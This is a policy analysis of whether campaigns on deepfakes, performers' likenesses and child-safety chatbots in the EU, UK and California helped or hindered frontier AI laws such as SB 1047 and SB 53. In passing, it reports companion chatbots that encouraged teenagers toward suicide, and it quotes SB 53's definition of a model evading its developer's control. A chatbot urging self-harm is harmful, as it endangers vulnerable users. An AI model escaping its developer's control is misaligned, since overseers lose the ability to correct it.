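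The best reading is that the Omnibus got a popular ban into law quickly, and that the ban made an unpopular delay to the rules on high-risk AI look better. The delay may hurt people whom an AI system unfairly rejects for a job in 2027. It doesn't obviously weaken the rules against catastrophe, because the AI Act deals with frontier models separately. Developers of general-purpose AI models have had their own duties since August 2025, with stricter ones for the most powerful models, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The Omnibus did not postpone these duties, and Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* notes that the Commission's enforcement powers also stayed on schedule for August 2026. The two sets of rules overlap somewhat, since an AI system that helps to run a power grid is high-risk and could be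 involved in a disaster. Still, the European case doesn't show that concern about present-day harm drew effort away from preventing catastrophe.

### Campaigns to hold model developers liable

Two years before the EU ban, some campaigners sought deepfake laws that covered AI developers. The Future of Life Institute launched its Campaign to Ban Deepfakes in February 2024. Its partners included the National Organization for Women, Encode Justice (later Encode) and SAG-AFTRA, whose members also wanted the NO FAKES Act, a federal bill on digital copies of people's voices and likenesses. The institute described the developers whose models make deepfakes possible as the core of the problem. The singer Annie Lennox joined that August and also called for the companies behind the models to be held accountable (Cumming, 2024, *ARA and Annie Lennox Speak Out on Deepfakes*).

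The institute also tried to connect deepfakes directly to catastrophe. In an April 2024 opinion article, its policy specialist Hamza Chaudhry argued that humanity was one convincing deepfake away from a global catastrophe. He was concerned about political instability and national security, a different route to disaster from the one Berry's experience suggests.

ControlAI, a British advocacy group, was a partner in the campaign and had begun its own in December 2023. ControlAI's *Disrupting The Deepfake Supply Chain* (2024), a proposal published in January, covered fraud and misinformation as well as sexual images. Under the proposal, creating and spreading deepfakes would be a crime, and victims could sue. Developers would have to show that their models could not produce sexual deepfakes or fraudulent content, that users could not easily defeat the safeguards, and that the training data contained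 nothing illegal. Companies providing access to the models would have to make reasonable efforts to detect and prevent misuse.

| | People who make or share images | Services and platforms | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act | Publishing, or threatening to publish, is a crime | Removal within 48 hours of a valid notice | No duty |
| EU ban | Using AI for this purpose is forbidden | Hosting left to other laws | No marketing of systems made for this purpose or lacking adequate safeguards |
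| ControlAI's 2024 proposal | Making and spreading are crimes; victims can sue | Companies giving access to models must try to prevent misuse | Proof that safeguards work and are hard to defeat; lawful training data |

Of the demands victims and campaigners made in these cases, ControlAI's call for proof that safeguards are hard to defeat was the closest to a measure for frontier AI, since a regulator could ask for the same kind of proof about safeguards against weapons misuse. It was also the most contested demand. EDRi and its partners argued in 2026 that a developer should not be liable merely because somebody can jailbreak a general-purpose system (trick it past its safeguards). They feared that developers would respond to such liability by blocking lawful material, including sexual health information and consensual adult content.

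The results ControlAI lists on its page *Campaign against Deepfakes* include the support of 64 UK legislators, a motion in the Scottish Parliament, an international coalition and draft bills for Britain and the United States, but no law. The EU ban later adopted something like the duty on developers, but the campaign had ended in June 2024, and the lawmakers were responding to Grok.

A British plan to criminalise making sexual deepfakes lapsed when the 2024 election was called (PoliticsHome (2025)). Labour's manifesto then promised both such an offence and "binding regulation" of the companies building the most powerful models, according to Howard Kennedy's *The regulatory gap in deepfake technology*. The new government took up the first promise in January 2025, and Parliament created an offence that year. By the end of 2025, the government had not produced a bill on powerful models.

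Causes other than redirection seem more important in explaining why a narrow fix went ahead while the frontier measure stalled. CARE (2025), a Christian charity, reported that the US administration was pressing Britain to let American companies develop AI. Companies also outnumbered other voices by almost nine to one in ministerial meetings on AI at the government department responsible for it, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an assessment co-written by members of a group that works with ControlAI.

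### Whether supporters followed ControlAI to superintelligence

In November 2024, ControlAI started briefing UK lawmakers about the risk of human extinction from superintelligent AI. It asked them to sign a statement calling for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, and 125 had signed by May 2026. ControlAI published its supporters' names for both causes, so readers can check who moved from one to the other.

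ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* page on deepfakes names 63 legislators. Of these, 22 (35%) are also among the 120 or so names under ControlAI's later *Campaign Statement* on superintelligence, compared with about 9% of all UK parliamentarians. The rate among those who could have signed is higher, since about fifteen of the 63 left the House of Commons at the 2024 election. One was Dehenna Davison, a Conservative whom deepfake makers had targeted. She had warned of "major problems" unless governments set up a proper framework for AI (Screenshot Media's *More than 30 female UK politicians targeted by deepfake porn campaign*), so her absence from the second list is little evidence of her views.

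Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who signed both lists, put forward an amendment in March 2026 that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. John McDonnell, who also signed both, was one of its co-sponsors. The Commons had not considered it by May. This is the clearest sign of carry-over in the deepfake cases, though it involves only a handful of legislators.

It is unclear whether deepfakes brought any of the 22 to the later cause. Lawmakers who sign one statement on AI are more likely to sign another, and two of the 22, Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron, had worked on technology law for years. ControlAI also already had a relationship with these legislators, which seems inconsistent with lgonza's assessment that the organisation started with no parliamentary contacts. More than four in five of the people who signed the superintelligence statement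 had not been on the deepfake list.

Gabriel Alfour, who designed the later superintelligence campaign, describes the deepfake campaign as one of several short campaigns that ControlAI ran to get its funding going, and does not defend it as a way of leading people to extinction risk (*The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*, 2026). He now thinks that advocates should tell lawmakers plainly about extinction, and that those who advised sticking to "current issues" were wrong. The sign-up rates partly support him. The deepfake campaign signed up roughly nine legislators a month and the superintelligence campaign about eight, so a familiar harm with identifiable victims gave only a small advantage, at least for collecting signatures.

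Commenters on Alfour's essay doubted how much those signatures meant. One looked up five MPs who had signed the superintelligence statement and found that only one, Ben Lake, had given a speech on the subject. For the others, the commenter found either nothing or remarks on deepfakes, Grok or the climate effects of data centres. The sample is very small, but it suggests that some MPs who signed a warning about extinction were still more interested in harms their constituents could already see.

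Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the essay appeared, accused ControlAI of exaggerating the danger of deepfakes and suspected that its real aim had been to slow down AI. Alfour denied that the campaign was misleading. As the dispute shows, when campaigners use present-day victims to build support for another cause, people may come to doubt their sincerity about both, even if the help they offer the victims is real.

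## Actors and artists in California's 2024 fight over frontier AI

SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, had joined the Campaign to Ban Deepfakes. In September 2024 it also urged Governor Newsom to sign SB 1047, a California bill meant to prevent disasters caused by the most powerful AI models. Later that month, more than 125 actors, directors, musicians and other entertainment figures made the same request in an open letter. Newsom vetoed the bill.

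Some of the union's members had already found themselves in sexual deepfakes, and others had had their likenesses stolen. AI was one of the main issues in the actors' 118-day strike in 2023. The strike ended with studios agreeing to get a performer's informed consent before making a digital replica (a computer-generated copy of the person's voice or likeness) and to pay for using it. Other creative workers feared for their jobs. Danny Lin, president of the Animation Guild, later told California legislators that Los Angeles was "bleeding out in front of my very eyes", according to Politico's *Hollywood's AI copyright frustrations boil over*. The film industry was already in trouble, so the remark doesn't show how much of the damage AI had done.

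### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill. The final text of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train, as well as models that a developer made by spending over $10 million on further training of a covered model.

The bill was about "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also meant harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Other harms to public safety of similar severity counted too. The developer's duties followed the life of the model:

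1. Before training, the developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol that explained how it would test for critical harm. It had to publish the protocol, with redactions where necessary.
2. Before release, it had to assess the model, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.
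3. From 2026, it had to hire an independent auditor every year. It also had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours.

The attorney general could sue a developer for damages or ask a court to order it to comply. If a violation killed or injured someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety, the developer could also face a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or up to 30% for later violations. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, the maximum would be about $10 million, then $30 million. The state could act on an imminent threat, whereas ordinary liability has the weakness of requiring a catastrophe to happen first and a plaintiff to survive it.

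SB 1047 would not have stopped a company from copying an actor's voice, required the company to pay the actor, or given the actor a right to sue over the copying.

### The reasons the union and the artists gave

The union's letter cited both catastrophic risks and present-day harms. The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom* (2024) reports that the letter described the bill's safeguards against cyberattacks on infrastructure and the development of biological weapons. The union also wrote that it "knows all too well the potential dangers that AI poses", and mentioned its members' experience of deepfake pornography and stolen likenesses. It called SB 1047 "a measured first step" towards protecting "our members and the public".

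The union cited the harm its members had suffered as evidence that it knew what happened when lawmakers did not regulate AI. It did not argue that testing a model for weapons risk would also protect actors from deepfakes.

The artists' open letter, published on 24 September, put more emphasis on catastrophic risk and said little about harm to the artists themselves. The signatories included J.J. Abrams, Shonda Rhimes, Jane Fonda, Pedro Pascal, Mark Hamill and SAG-AFTRA's president, Fran Drescher. They thanked Newsom for signing bills the week before to protect artists, but wrote that SB 1047 was "not about protecting artists — it's about protecting everyone". They cited warnings from current and former employees of leading AI companies that the most powerful models might soon make biological weapons easier to obtain and help attackers disrupt critical infrastructure. They wrote that such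 threats were no longer science fiction. According to The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill*, one of the signatories drafted the letter, so a safety group probably didn't write it for them.

Other supporters started from different concerns. The National Organization for Women (NOW), which had also campaigned against sexual deepfakes, wrote to Newsom in the same week as the union. ParentsTogether Action (2024), which says it represents more than three million families, wrote on 17 September, weeks before Megan Garcia's lawsuit made teenagers' use of companion chatbots a national story. After the veto, the actors Mark Ruffalo and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who had both signed the artists' letter, published an opinion article in TIME. The table compares what each cited.

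| Supporter | Harm that had already happened | Danger still to come |
|---|---|---|
| SAG-AFTRA | Sexual deepfakes of members; stolen likenesses | Cyberattacks on infrastructure; biological weapons |
| Artists' open letter | None in support of the bill | Biological weapons; cyberattacks on infrastructure |
| NOW | The history of social media | Dangers that AI experts warn about, which NOW expected to fall hardest on women and other vulnerable groups |
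| ParentsTogether Action | Social media; gun violence | "Large-scale risks to society" |
| Ruffalo and Gordon-Levitt | AI's threat to actors' livelihoods | Wider job losses; human extinction; biological weapons; cyberattacks |

Everyone in the table mentioned a large future danger, but only the union and the two actors based their arguments on what AI had already done to people like them. The parents' group named no victim and argued that parents had reacted too late to social media and now had a chance to act early.

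Ruffalo and Gordon-Levitt gave the clearest account in 2024 of how a present-day grievance about AI could lead to concern about its other risks. Actors, they wrote, had "gotten a crash course" in the downsides of AI because it threatened their work. They added that anyone who studied the research would find that job losses were only one of the problems ahead, and that others were "even more alarming". By their account, the threat to their work made them pay attention, and scientists and engineers told them what else to worry about. Both actors, however, already had a long record of activism.

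### Two bills signed and one vetoed

On 17 September, Newsom signed two bills sponsored by SAG-AFTRA at the union's headquarters in Los Angeles. AB 2602 targets contracts that let a company use a digital replica in place of a performer's own work without saying reasonably specifically how it will use the replica, when the performer had no lawyer or union representation. AB 1836 bars the use of a dead performer's voice or likeness in a digital replica without the estate's consent, and removes earlier exemptions for film and television (SAG-AFTRA).

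Few legislators had voted against either bill. The state Senate passed AB 2602 by 37 to 1, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA celebrates passage of California AI bill regulating use of digital replicas* (2024). AB 1836 cleared a Senate committee by 11 to 0 after the union's vice president, Jodi Long, testified. Long said people should be able to die without fear of becoming "someone else's unpaid digital puppet" (SAG-AFTRA). Both bills regulate people who want to use a particular performer's replica, so they posed little threat to the companies that build AI models.

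SB 1047 had also passed both houses by large majorities, but it had much stronger opponents. Google, Meta and OpenAI wrote against it, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led a campaign to stop it, and Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, opposed it. After the bill was amended, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Newsom (2024) vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost. He wrote that small, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill would impose strict standards on a large model even when people used it for basic tasks. The objection about small models has some force. The bill let a state agency revise the computing threshold from 2027, but the $100 million minimum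 would have stayed, so the law could not have covered a cheap and dangerous model. It is less clear why this gap made it better to have no rule for expensive models.

Newsom also compared SB 1047 with other AI bills, writing that he had signed more than a dozen in the previous 30 days on "specific, known risks". In an interview shortly before the veto, he had asked which AI risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical, and said he could not "solve for everything". This put SB 1047 at a disadvantage however many performers supported it, because nobody could demonstrate a critical harm the way performers could demonstrate their injury.

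A person in touch with the artists told The Verge that some felt Newsom had "played them" by signing the replica bills with great fanfare, so that the public would think he had approved every AI bill they cared about. The person said others still trusted him to sign.

The complaint has some merit, since the narrow bills gave Newsom a record to cite when he rejected the frontier measure. But that is not enough to show redirection, because the performers were still concerned enough to publish their letter a week after they got what they wanted for themselves. Newsom also had other reasons for a veto. He had said publicly that he wanted California to keep its dominance in AI, and he feared a "chilling effect" on developers who share their models openly. He would probably have vetoed the bill even if the replica bills had never reached him.

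There is also little sign that the performers changed any votes. The legislature had finished with SB 1047 on 29 August, before the union or the artists wrote to Newsom. Newsom was the only person left to persuade. The signatories included some of his best-known supporters, such as Abrams, who had given $32,400 to his 2022 campaign, but they did not persuade him. Newsom told the Los Angeles Times, which covered the letter in *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom* (2024), that decisions like this one depended on how persuasive the last person on the call had been.

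### What creative workers have asked for since

California passed another frontier AI law, SB 53, in 2025, while SAG-AFTRA put much of its effort into likeness and copyright. The union sponsored AB 412, a bill to make developers more open about the copyrighted material they use to train generative AI (SAG-AFTRA, 2025). That October, Newsom signed SB 683, another law on performers' likenesses, and the union thanked him for acting "against AI abuse" (TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Praises Governor Newsom for Taking Action 'Against AI Abuse'* (2025)). Around the same time, it condemned Tilly Norwood, a synthetic "actress", as software trained on the work of performers who had neither consented nor been paid (TheWrap).

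In a statement for a Senate meeting on AI, SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, had said that for the union good regulation "starts with" protecting its members' voices and likenesses. In 2024 the union was tracking 18 AI bills besides SB 1047, mostly about entertainment. SB 1047 was the first AI bill outside its own industry that it had supported.

Its main federal goal is the NO FAKES Act, which would give everyone a property right in their own voice and visual likeness. The bill would prohibit distributing unauthorised deepfakes and offering products or services designed mainly to make them. Platforms would have to remove unauthorised deepfakes, with penalties of up to $750,000 for each one if they made no good-faith effort. Exemptions include parody, news and documentaries. Unlike the Take It Down Act, the bill would give people a formal way to challenge mistaken removals.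 The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it by voice vote on 18 June 2026, as reported in Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026).

Like the Take It Down Act, NO FAKES would leave most developers of general-purpose models alone, because they can say their products are not mainly for making deepfakes. TikTok and YouTube support it. NetChoice, an industry group, opposes it because it expects platforms to delete lawful material to avoid the penalties. More than 16,000 people signed the union's open letter for the bill, and Sean Astin, an actor who had signed the 2024 letter and was by then the union's president, said that "unchecked AI can ruin lives" (Fuster (2026), in *SAG-AFTRA's Anti-Deepfake Bill Endorsement Draws 16,000 Signatures*). On 30 September 2026, Ted Cruz blocked a bill that Marsha Blackburn had brought to the Senate floor to let people sue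 over AI deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). The description fits NO FAKES, which Cruz had criticised in committee on free speech grounds.

Authors have had more success in court. Anthropic settled claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to "Where US Courts Stand on AI Training" (The Rio Times, November 2026).

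Creative groups also opposed federal preemption of state AI laws. In May 2025 the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of unions, record companies and other arts organisations, wrote to Senate leaders against a proposed moratorium on such laws. Its letter, which an artists' rights group republished in The Trichordist's *@human_artistry Campaign Letter Opposing AI Safe Harbor Moratorium in Big Beautiful Bill* (2025), listed public safety before creators' rights. Its examples were deepfakes and discrimination, but the moratorium would also have threatened state frontier laws, so artists defending their own protections helped defend those laws too. That common interest may not last, because NO FAKES has since become a bargaining item in talks on preemption.

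### A shared opponent or a shared fear

Performers may have supported SB 1047 in 2024 because they and the bill's authors had the same opponent, large technology companies. Ruffalo responded to Newsom's hesitation with a remark about bowing to billionaires (Daily Dot). Signatories of the open letter asked the governor to stand up for everyone and not "just for a few Silicon Valley giants". NOW's president, Christian Nunes, described the bill as part of a wider effort to hold large technology companies accountable. The comedian Adam Conover, who posted a video for the bill, dismissed most talk of a robot uprising as "fluff and BS and marketing", but thought the billionaires running the industry were creating real risks. SAG-AFTRA had also supported a proposal, unrelated to frontier models, to make technology platforms pay for local journalism.

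The other explanation is that the artists had come to share the fear of catastrophic AI risk. Jason Winston George, an actor on the union's board, compared the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to Robert Oppenheimer and called performers "the canaries in the coal mine". Astin wrote to Newsom that SB 1047 was still necessary because no other bill regulated the largest models. The person in touch with the artists said many had read the whole bill and formed opinions on particular provisions. They could have signed without doing so if they only wanted to annoy technology companies.

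Signatures on the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence give some idea of whether the fear lasted. Gordon-Levitt, the actor Stephen Fry and the musician will.i.am all signed the call, which would keep the prohibition in place until there is broad scientific agreement that superintelligence can be developed safely and strong public support for doing so. In their published comments, Fry wrote about a power that people could neither understand nor control, while Gordon-Levitt wrote about companies building AI that imitates people, preys on children and sells advertising. A year earlier Gordon-Levitt had warned of extinction and biological weapons, but his case against superintelligence now sounded more like a complaint about the companies' current products.

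The best reading combines the two explanations. Performers had already fought over AI and distrusted the companies, so they were ready to believe the industry's own engineers when they warned of something worse. The shared opponent seems to explain why so many joined quickly, while fear of something worse better explains why they chose this bill and described it as they did. It is harder to say how far this extended beyond the union's leaders and the best-known names. SAG-AFTRA asked its 160,000 members to support SB 1047, but only about eleven are known to have posted in favour of it before the open letter.

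## California's three bills of 2025 on chatbots and frontier models

In September 2025, a year after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the California legislature sent him two bills on chatbots and one on frontier models. He signed the frontier bill, SB 53, on 29 September. On 13 October he signed the milder chatbot bill, SB 243, and vetoed the stricter one, AB 1064. The final votes in the table come from LegiScan's *CA SB243*, LegiScan's *CA SB53* and FastDemocracy's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act*.

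| | SB 243 | AB 1064 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Steve Padilla, state senator | Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, Assembly member | Scott Wiener, state senator |
| Subject | Safeguards on companion chatbots | Which companion chatbots companies may offer to children | What frontier developers disclose about catastrophic risk |
| Prominent campaigners | Megan Garcia; a psychiatrists' association | Common Sense Media; the state attorney general, Rob Bonta | Encode; Secure AI Project; Economic Security California Action |
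| Final Assembly vote | 59–1 | 60–8 | 59–7 |
| Final Senate vote | 33–3 | 31–6 | 29–8 |
| Governor | Signed | Vetoed | Signed |

### SB 243 and Megan Garcia's testimony

According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 243* (2025), the bill requires companies that operate companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing the chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and to publish the protocol's details. The protocol must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Companies must also tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person would be misled.

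If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break, and it must take reasonable measures against sexual content. From July 2027, operators must report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. This is a version of the right to sue that Hawley and Durbin had called for at the September hearing.

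Garcia did more for SB 243 than any other victim did for any of the three bills. She held a press conference with Padilla and testified at several hearings, including one on 8 July 2025 described in *Heartbreaking testimony in California Assembly for AI companion chatbot bill SB 243* (2025). After the Raines sued OpenAI that August, Padilla wrote to every member of the legislature about Adam's death. *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*, from Padilla's office, quotes Garcia as saying that a companion chatbot would no longer be able to speak to a child about suicide. The law is weaker than that, because each operator writes its own protocol. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which opposed the bill on free speech grounds, complained that it was unclear what protocol would be sufficient.

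In July, the California Legislature's *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025) would have required operators to take reasonable steps against design that keeps people engaged by manipulating their emotions. The final bill has no such requirement. The Assembly also removed a requirement for outside audits, exempted some products and delayed the starting date.

Lima-Strong (2025), in *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*, reported that Newsom's office had consulted on the last amendments to SB 243. Common Sense Media and the Tech Oversight Project withdrew their support just before the final votes because they thought the negotiations had weakened the bill. Two technology trade groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the Chamber of Progress, came to favour SB 243 as the alternative to AB 1064. A third, TechNet, continued to oppose both bills.

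This is close to what Leicht had predicted, since part of the industry accepted a narrow fix to avoid a stricter rule. But Garcia, the campaign's best-known victim, did not see it that way. When Newsom signed SB 243, she praised leaders who were "on the side of American families and not influenced by big tech". Organisations working on the same issue were disappointed, and Bauer-Kahan, whose bill Newsom had just vetoed, said he had sided with Big Tech over families who had lost children.

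### How AB 1064 lost its audits

AB 1064 began as a much larger bill. Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's office's *Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan Introduces Groundbreaking Bill to Regulate AI Use for Children* (2025) lists the provisions of February 2025:

- a standards board to oversee AI systems that children use
- risk assessments by developers, with evaluations of high-risk systems before and after release
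- a public registry of products, reports of harmful incidents and periodic independent audits
- a ban on some uses with children, including emotionally manipulative chatbots, emotion detection and social scoring

The California Legislature's *AB 1064* would have placed a nine-member board in the state's Government Operations Agency, with the governor, the Senate and the Assembly each choosing three members. Under the bill, the attorney general could have sought penalties, and a child who suffered harm could have sued.

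AB 1064 was closer in structure to SB 1047 than to SB 243. SB 1047 also combined assessment before release, independent audits and incident reports, and would have placed its board in the same agency. AB 1064's auditors would have checked whether a product could injure a child, while SB 1047's would have checked whether a model could help cause mass casualties. AB 1064 would have given California a state body with experience of testing AI products, which would have been useful to anyone who later wanted it to test for other risks.

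Supporters gave up that structure partly because of its cost to the state. The 23 May version, described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), mainly prohibited developers from making certain AI products for children, or training them on children's personal information. The final version barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of harmful conduct, such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexual exchanges.

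Common Sense Media campaigned for the final version too, but Danny Weiss preferred the original because it required someone to test a product before children used it. The final version set a demanding standard but left out the auditor who could have checked whether a product met it. It also did not protect adults, although Raine had wanted it to.

Removing the audits probably also made the bill easier to attack. Under the first version, a company could at least have pointed to a favourable audit. Without one, a company could reasonably conclude that the safest course was to exclude minors, because almost any general chatbot can be made to say something harmful. Newsom raised this objection in his veto message and added that California could not prepare young people for a world full of AI by keeping them from using it.

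The industry had made similar arguments in advertisements, opinion articles and letters. CCIA (2025) and its allies told Newsom that amendments had generally improved the bill, but that its definitions were still vague and its standards for what a company should know were unreasonable. Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) reported that other critics said the bill would require chatbots to be factually accurate, which would make companies and regulators judges of fact. Newsom had feared the bill would lead to a ban on minors' use of chatbots. Within four months of his veto, Meta and Character.AI had themselves stopped minors from using their chatbots, Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* (2026) reported.

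In the same veto message, Newsom promised to develop a children's AI bill in 2026 that would build on the framework of Padilla's SB 243. The message is also the best evidence of why he signed that bill, which limited how companion chatbots behave but left open whether children could use them.

### What SB 53 requires

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he set up a working group of experts on frontier models. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* traces the new law, SB 53, to the group's June 2025 report. In the spring of 2025 the bill covered only whistleblower protections and a public computing cluster called CalCompute. Wiener added the transparency rules later.

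The stricter duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) explains how they work:

1. The developer publishes a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, whether it uses outside assessors, and how it protects its models from theft.
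2. When it releases a new frontier model, it publishes a report that summarises its risk assessments and their results.
3. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally.
4. It reports a critical safety incident within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert the authorities within 24 hours.

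Smaller companies that reach the computing threshold have to publish only basic information about a model, but they must also report incidents. Employees who work on safety are protected when they report dangers. A large developer that breaks these rules, or fails to follow its own framework, can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 does not set how safe a model must be or let the state block a release. Anthropic supported the bill and wrote that it would formalise what many frontier companies already did. The bill is valuable mainly because it makes those practices enforceable, so a company under competitive pressure cannot quietly drop them.

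Wiener and his negotiating partners narrowed SB 53 too. The amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and removed independent audits that would have started in 2030. All three bills included outside audits at some stage, but none did when it reached the governor. This matters for the case for carry-over because Weiss and Miles Brundage hoped audits would both serve children and catch more serious dangers. Concern about children was not enough to keep audits in the chatbot bills, nor were expert warnings about catastrophe enough to keep them in SB 53.

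Newsom wrote in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025) that the law would strengthen the state's ability to monitor, evaluate and respond to critical safety incidents. In 2024 he had signed bills on known risks and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. He nearly reversed that pattern in 2025, when he signed SB-53, which addressed harms nobody had yet suffered, and vetoed a bill responding to harm suffered by named victims.

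Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which could have stopped a company from releasing a model, and AB 1064, which could have cut companies off from a large group of customers. He signed SB 53 and SB 243, which require disclosures, protocols and reports. He appears to have cared more about how much a bill restricted companies than about whether the harm it addressed already had victims.

### Whether victims played any part in SB 53

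No parent testified at the bill's last committee hearing, on 11 September 2025, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The two supporting witnesses were Adam Billen of Encode, who compared AI with unregulated social media, and Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, who spoke about CalCompute. Billen described bringing 20 high school and college students to the capitol a few weeks earlier, but he presented them as young people with a stake in the future and mentioned no harm to them.

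The deaths came up only when Diane Dixon, the committee's Republican vice chair, asked Wiener for the worst case he had in mind. He listed weapons and attacks on banks and the electric grid. Then he said that models had tried to get children to kill themselves, which he called "catastrophic for that family" but said "may or may not fall into the definitions in this bill". Dixon agreed that his examples were horrific and asked whether bad actors would obey the law.

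Wiener was right to be cautious. In SB 53, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
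- evaded the control of its developer or user

One teenager's death cannot meet that definition. Developers must report a somewhat wider set of incidents, including any death caused by loss of control of a frontier model. Somebody could try to argue that a chatbot that encourages a suicide against its developer's instructions is out of control, but nobody argued this at the hearing. A family like the Raines therefore gained very little from SB 53 in its own case.

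The committee's list of SB 53's supporters does include organisations that work with families, among them Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction, ParentsTogether Action and the Children's Advocacy Institute. Common Sense Media's support is the best sign in this episode that concern about chatbot harms carried over to catastrophic risk, because the group was fighting for AB 1064 at the same time. ParentsTogether Action's support is weaker evidence, because it had already supported SB 1047 before the public knew of the chatbot deaths. Endorsing a bill also takes little effort, and none of these groups sponsored SB 53 or spoke for it that day. SAG-AFTRA, which had urged Newsom to sign SB 1047, is not on the list.

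Bauer-Kahan is the clearest link between the two causes. She chaired the September hearing and presented SB 53 on the Assembly floor the next day, just after her own bill had cleared its last vote. She praised SB 53 for protecting whistleblowers and creating CalCompute, but did not mention children. The people working on the two subjects appear to have helped each other, but there is no sign that victims' stories got SB 53 passed.

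### Comparing the votes on SB 243 and SB 53

The Assembly voted on SB 243 on 10 September and on SB 53 two days later. Each bill received 59 votes, and 52 members voted for both, according to the names listed in the Senate's analysis of SB 243 and FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models*. Most of the association between the two votes disappears when members are sorted by party, so the overlap is not strong evidence of a separate link between support for children's safety and support for frontier rules.

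| Assembly members | Voted for SB 243 | Voted for SB 53 | Voted for both | Expected for both if the votes were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 Democrats | 55 | 55 | 50 | About 50 |
| 20 Republicans | 4 | 4 | 2 | About 1 |

The last column shows how many members of each party would have supported both bills if their votes on the two were unrelated. For Democrats this is 55 × 55 ÷ 60, or 50.4. About 50 of the 60 Democrats did vote for both, so knowing that a Democrat voted for the chatbot bill does little to predict that member's vote on the frontier bill.

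The two Republicans who supported both, Dixon and Kate Sanchez, also voted for the final AB 1064. They are too few to show a pattern, and Dixon's questions at the hearing were about innovation and enforcement. Most Republicans recorded no vote on SB 243, and only Carl DeMaio voted against it. Since a bill needs a majority of all 80 members to pass, not voting has the same effect as voting no, but it lets a politician avoid openly opposing a bill named for children's safety.

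Eight senators voted against SB 53 once it contained rules for frontier developers. In May it had passed the Senate 37 to 0, with votes from five Republicans who opposed SB 243 in June, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). But the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) shows that in the spring the bill still dealt only with whistleblowers and CalCompute.

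The votes cannot show that concern about chatbots carried over to frontier AI, but the year's results count against the idea that it drew energy away. California had no frontier law in January 2025, and Newsom signed one, SB 53, before he decided on either children's bill. If concern about chatbots took any energy away from SB 53, it wasn't enough to stop the bill.

### The children's campaign in 2026

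The Assembly formally dropped AB 1064 on 22 January 2026. Common Sense Media had said it would try again, and early that year it joined OpenAI in backing a proposed California ballot measure. The partnership was surprising because, four months earlier, the group's Robbie Torney had testified beside Matthew Raine, whose family was suing OpenAI over Adam's death.

According to Bloomberg Government, the measure would require chatbot companies to protect users under 18 and would ban advertising aimed at children and the sale of their data. Critics saw it as a way to avoid stricter state rules. More than 70 consumer, digital rights and anti-violence organisations supported a rival model bill that would treat chatbots as products, make companies liable for harm and let a state's attorney general write safety rules.

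Their suspicion is understandable, since OpenAI gained a say in the terms. But Common Sense Media had its own reasons. The previous autumn it had seen one bill cut back in negotiations and lost another to a veto, and a governor cannot veto a ballot measure. Either way, the measure was a narrow fix, and the terms Bloomberg Government reported did not include the safety audits Weiss had wanted in 2025.

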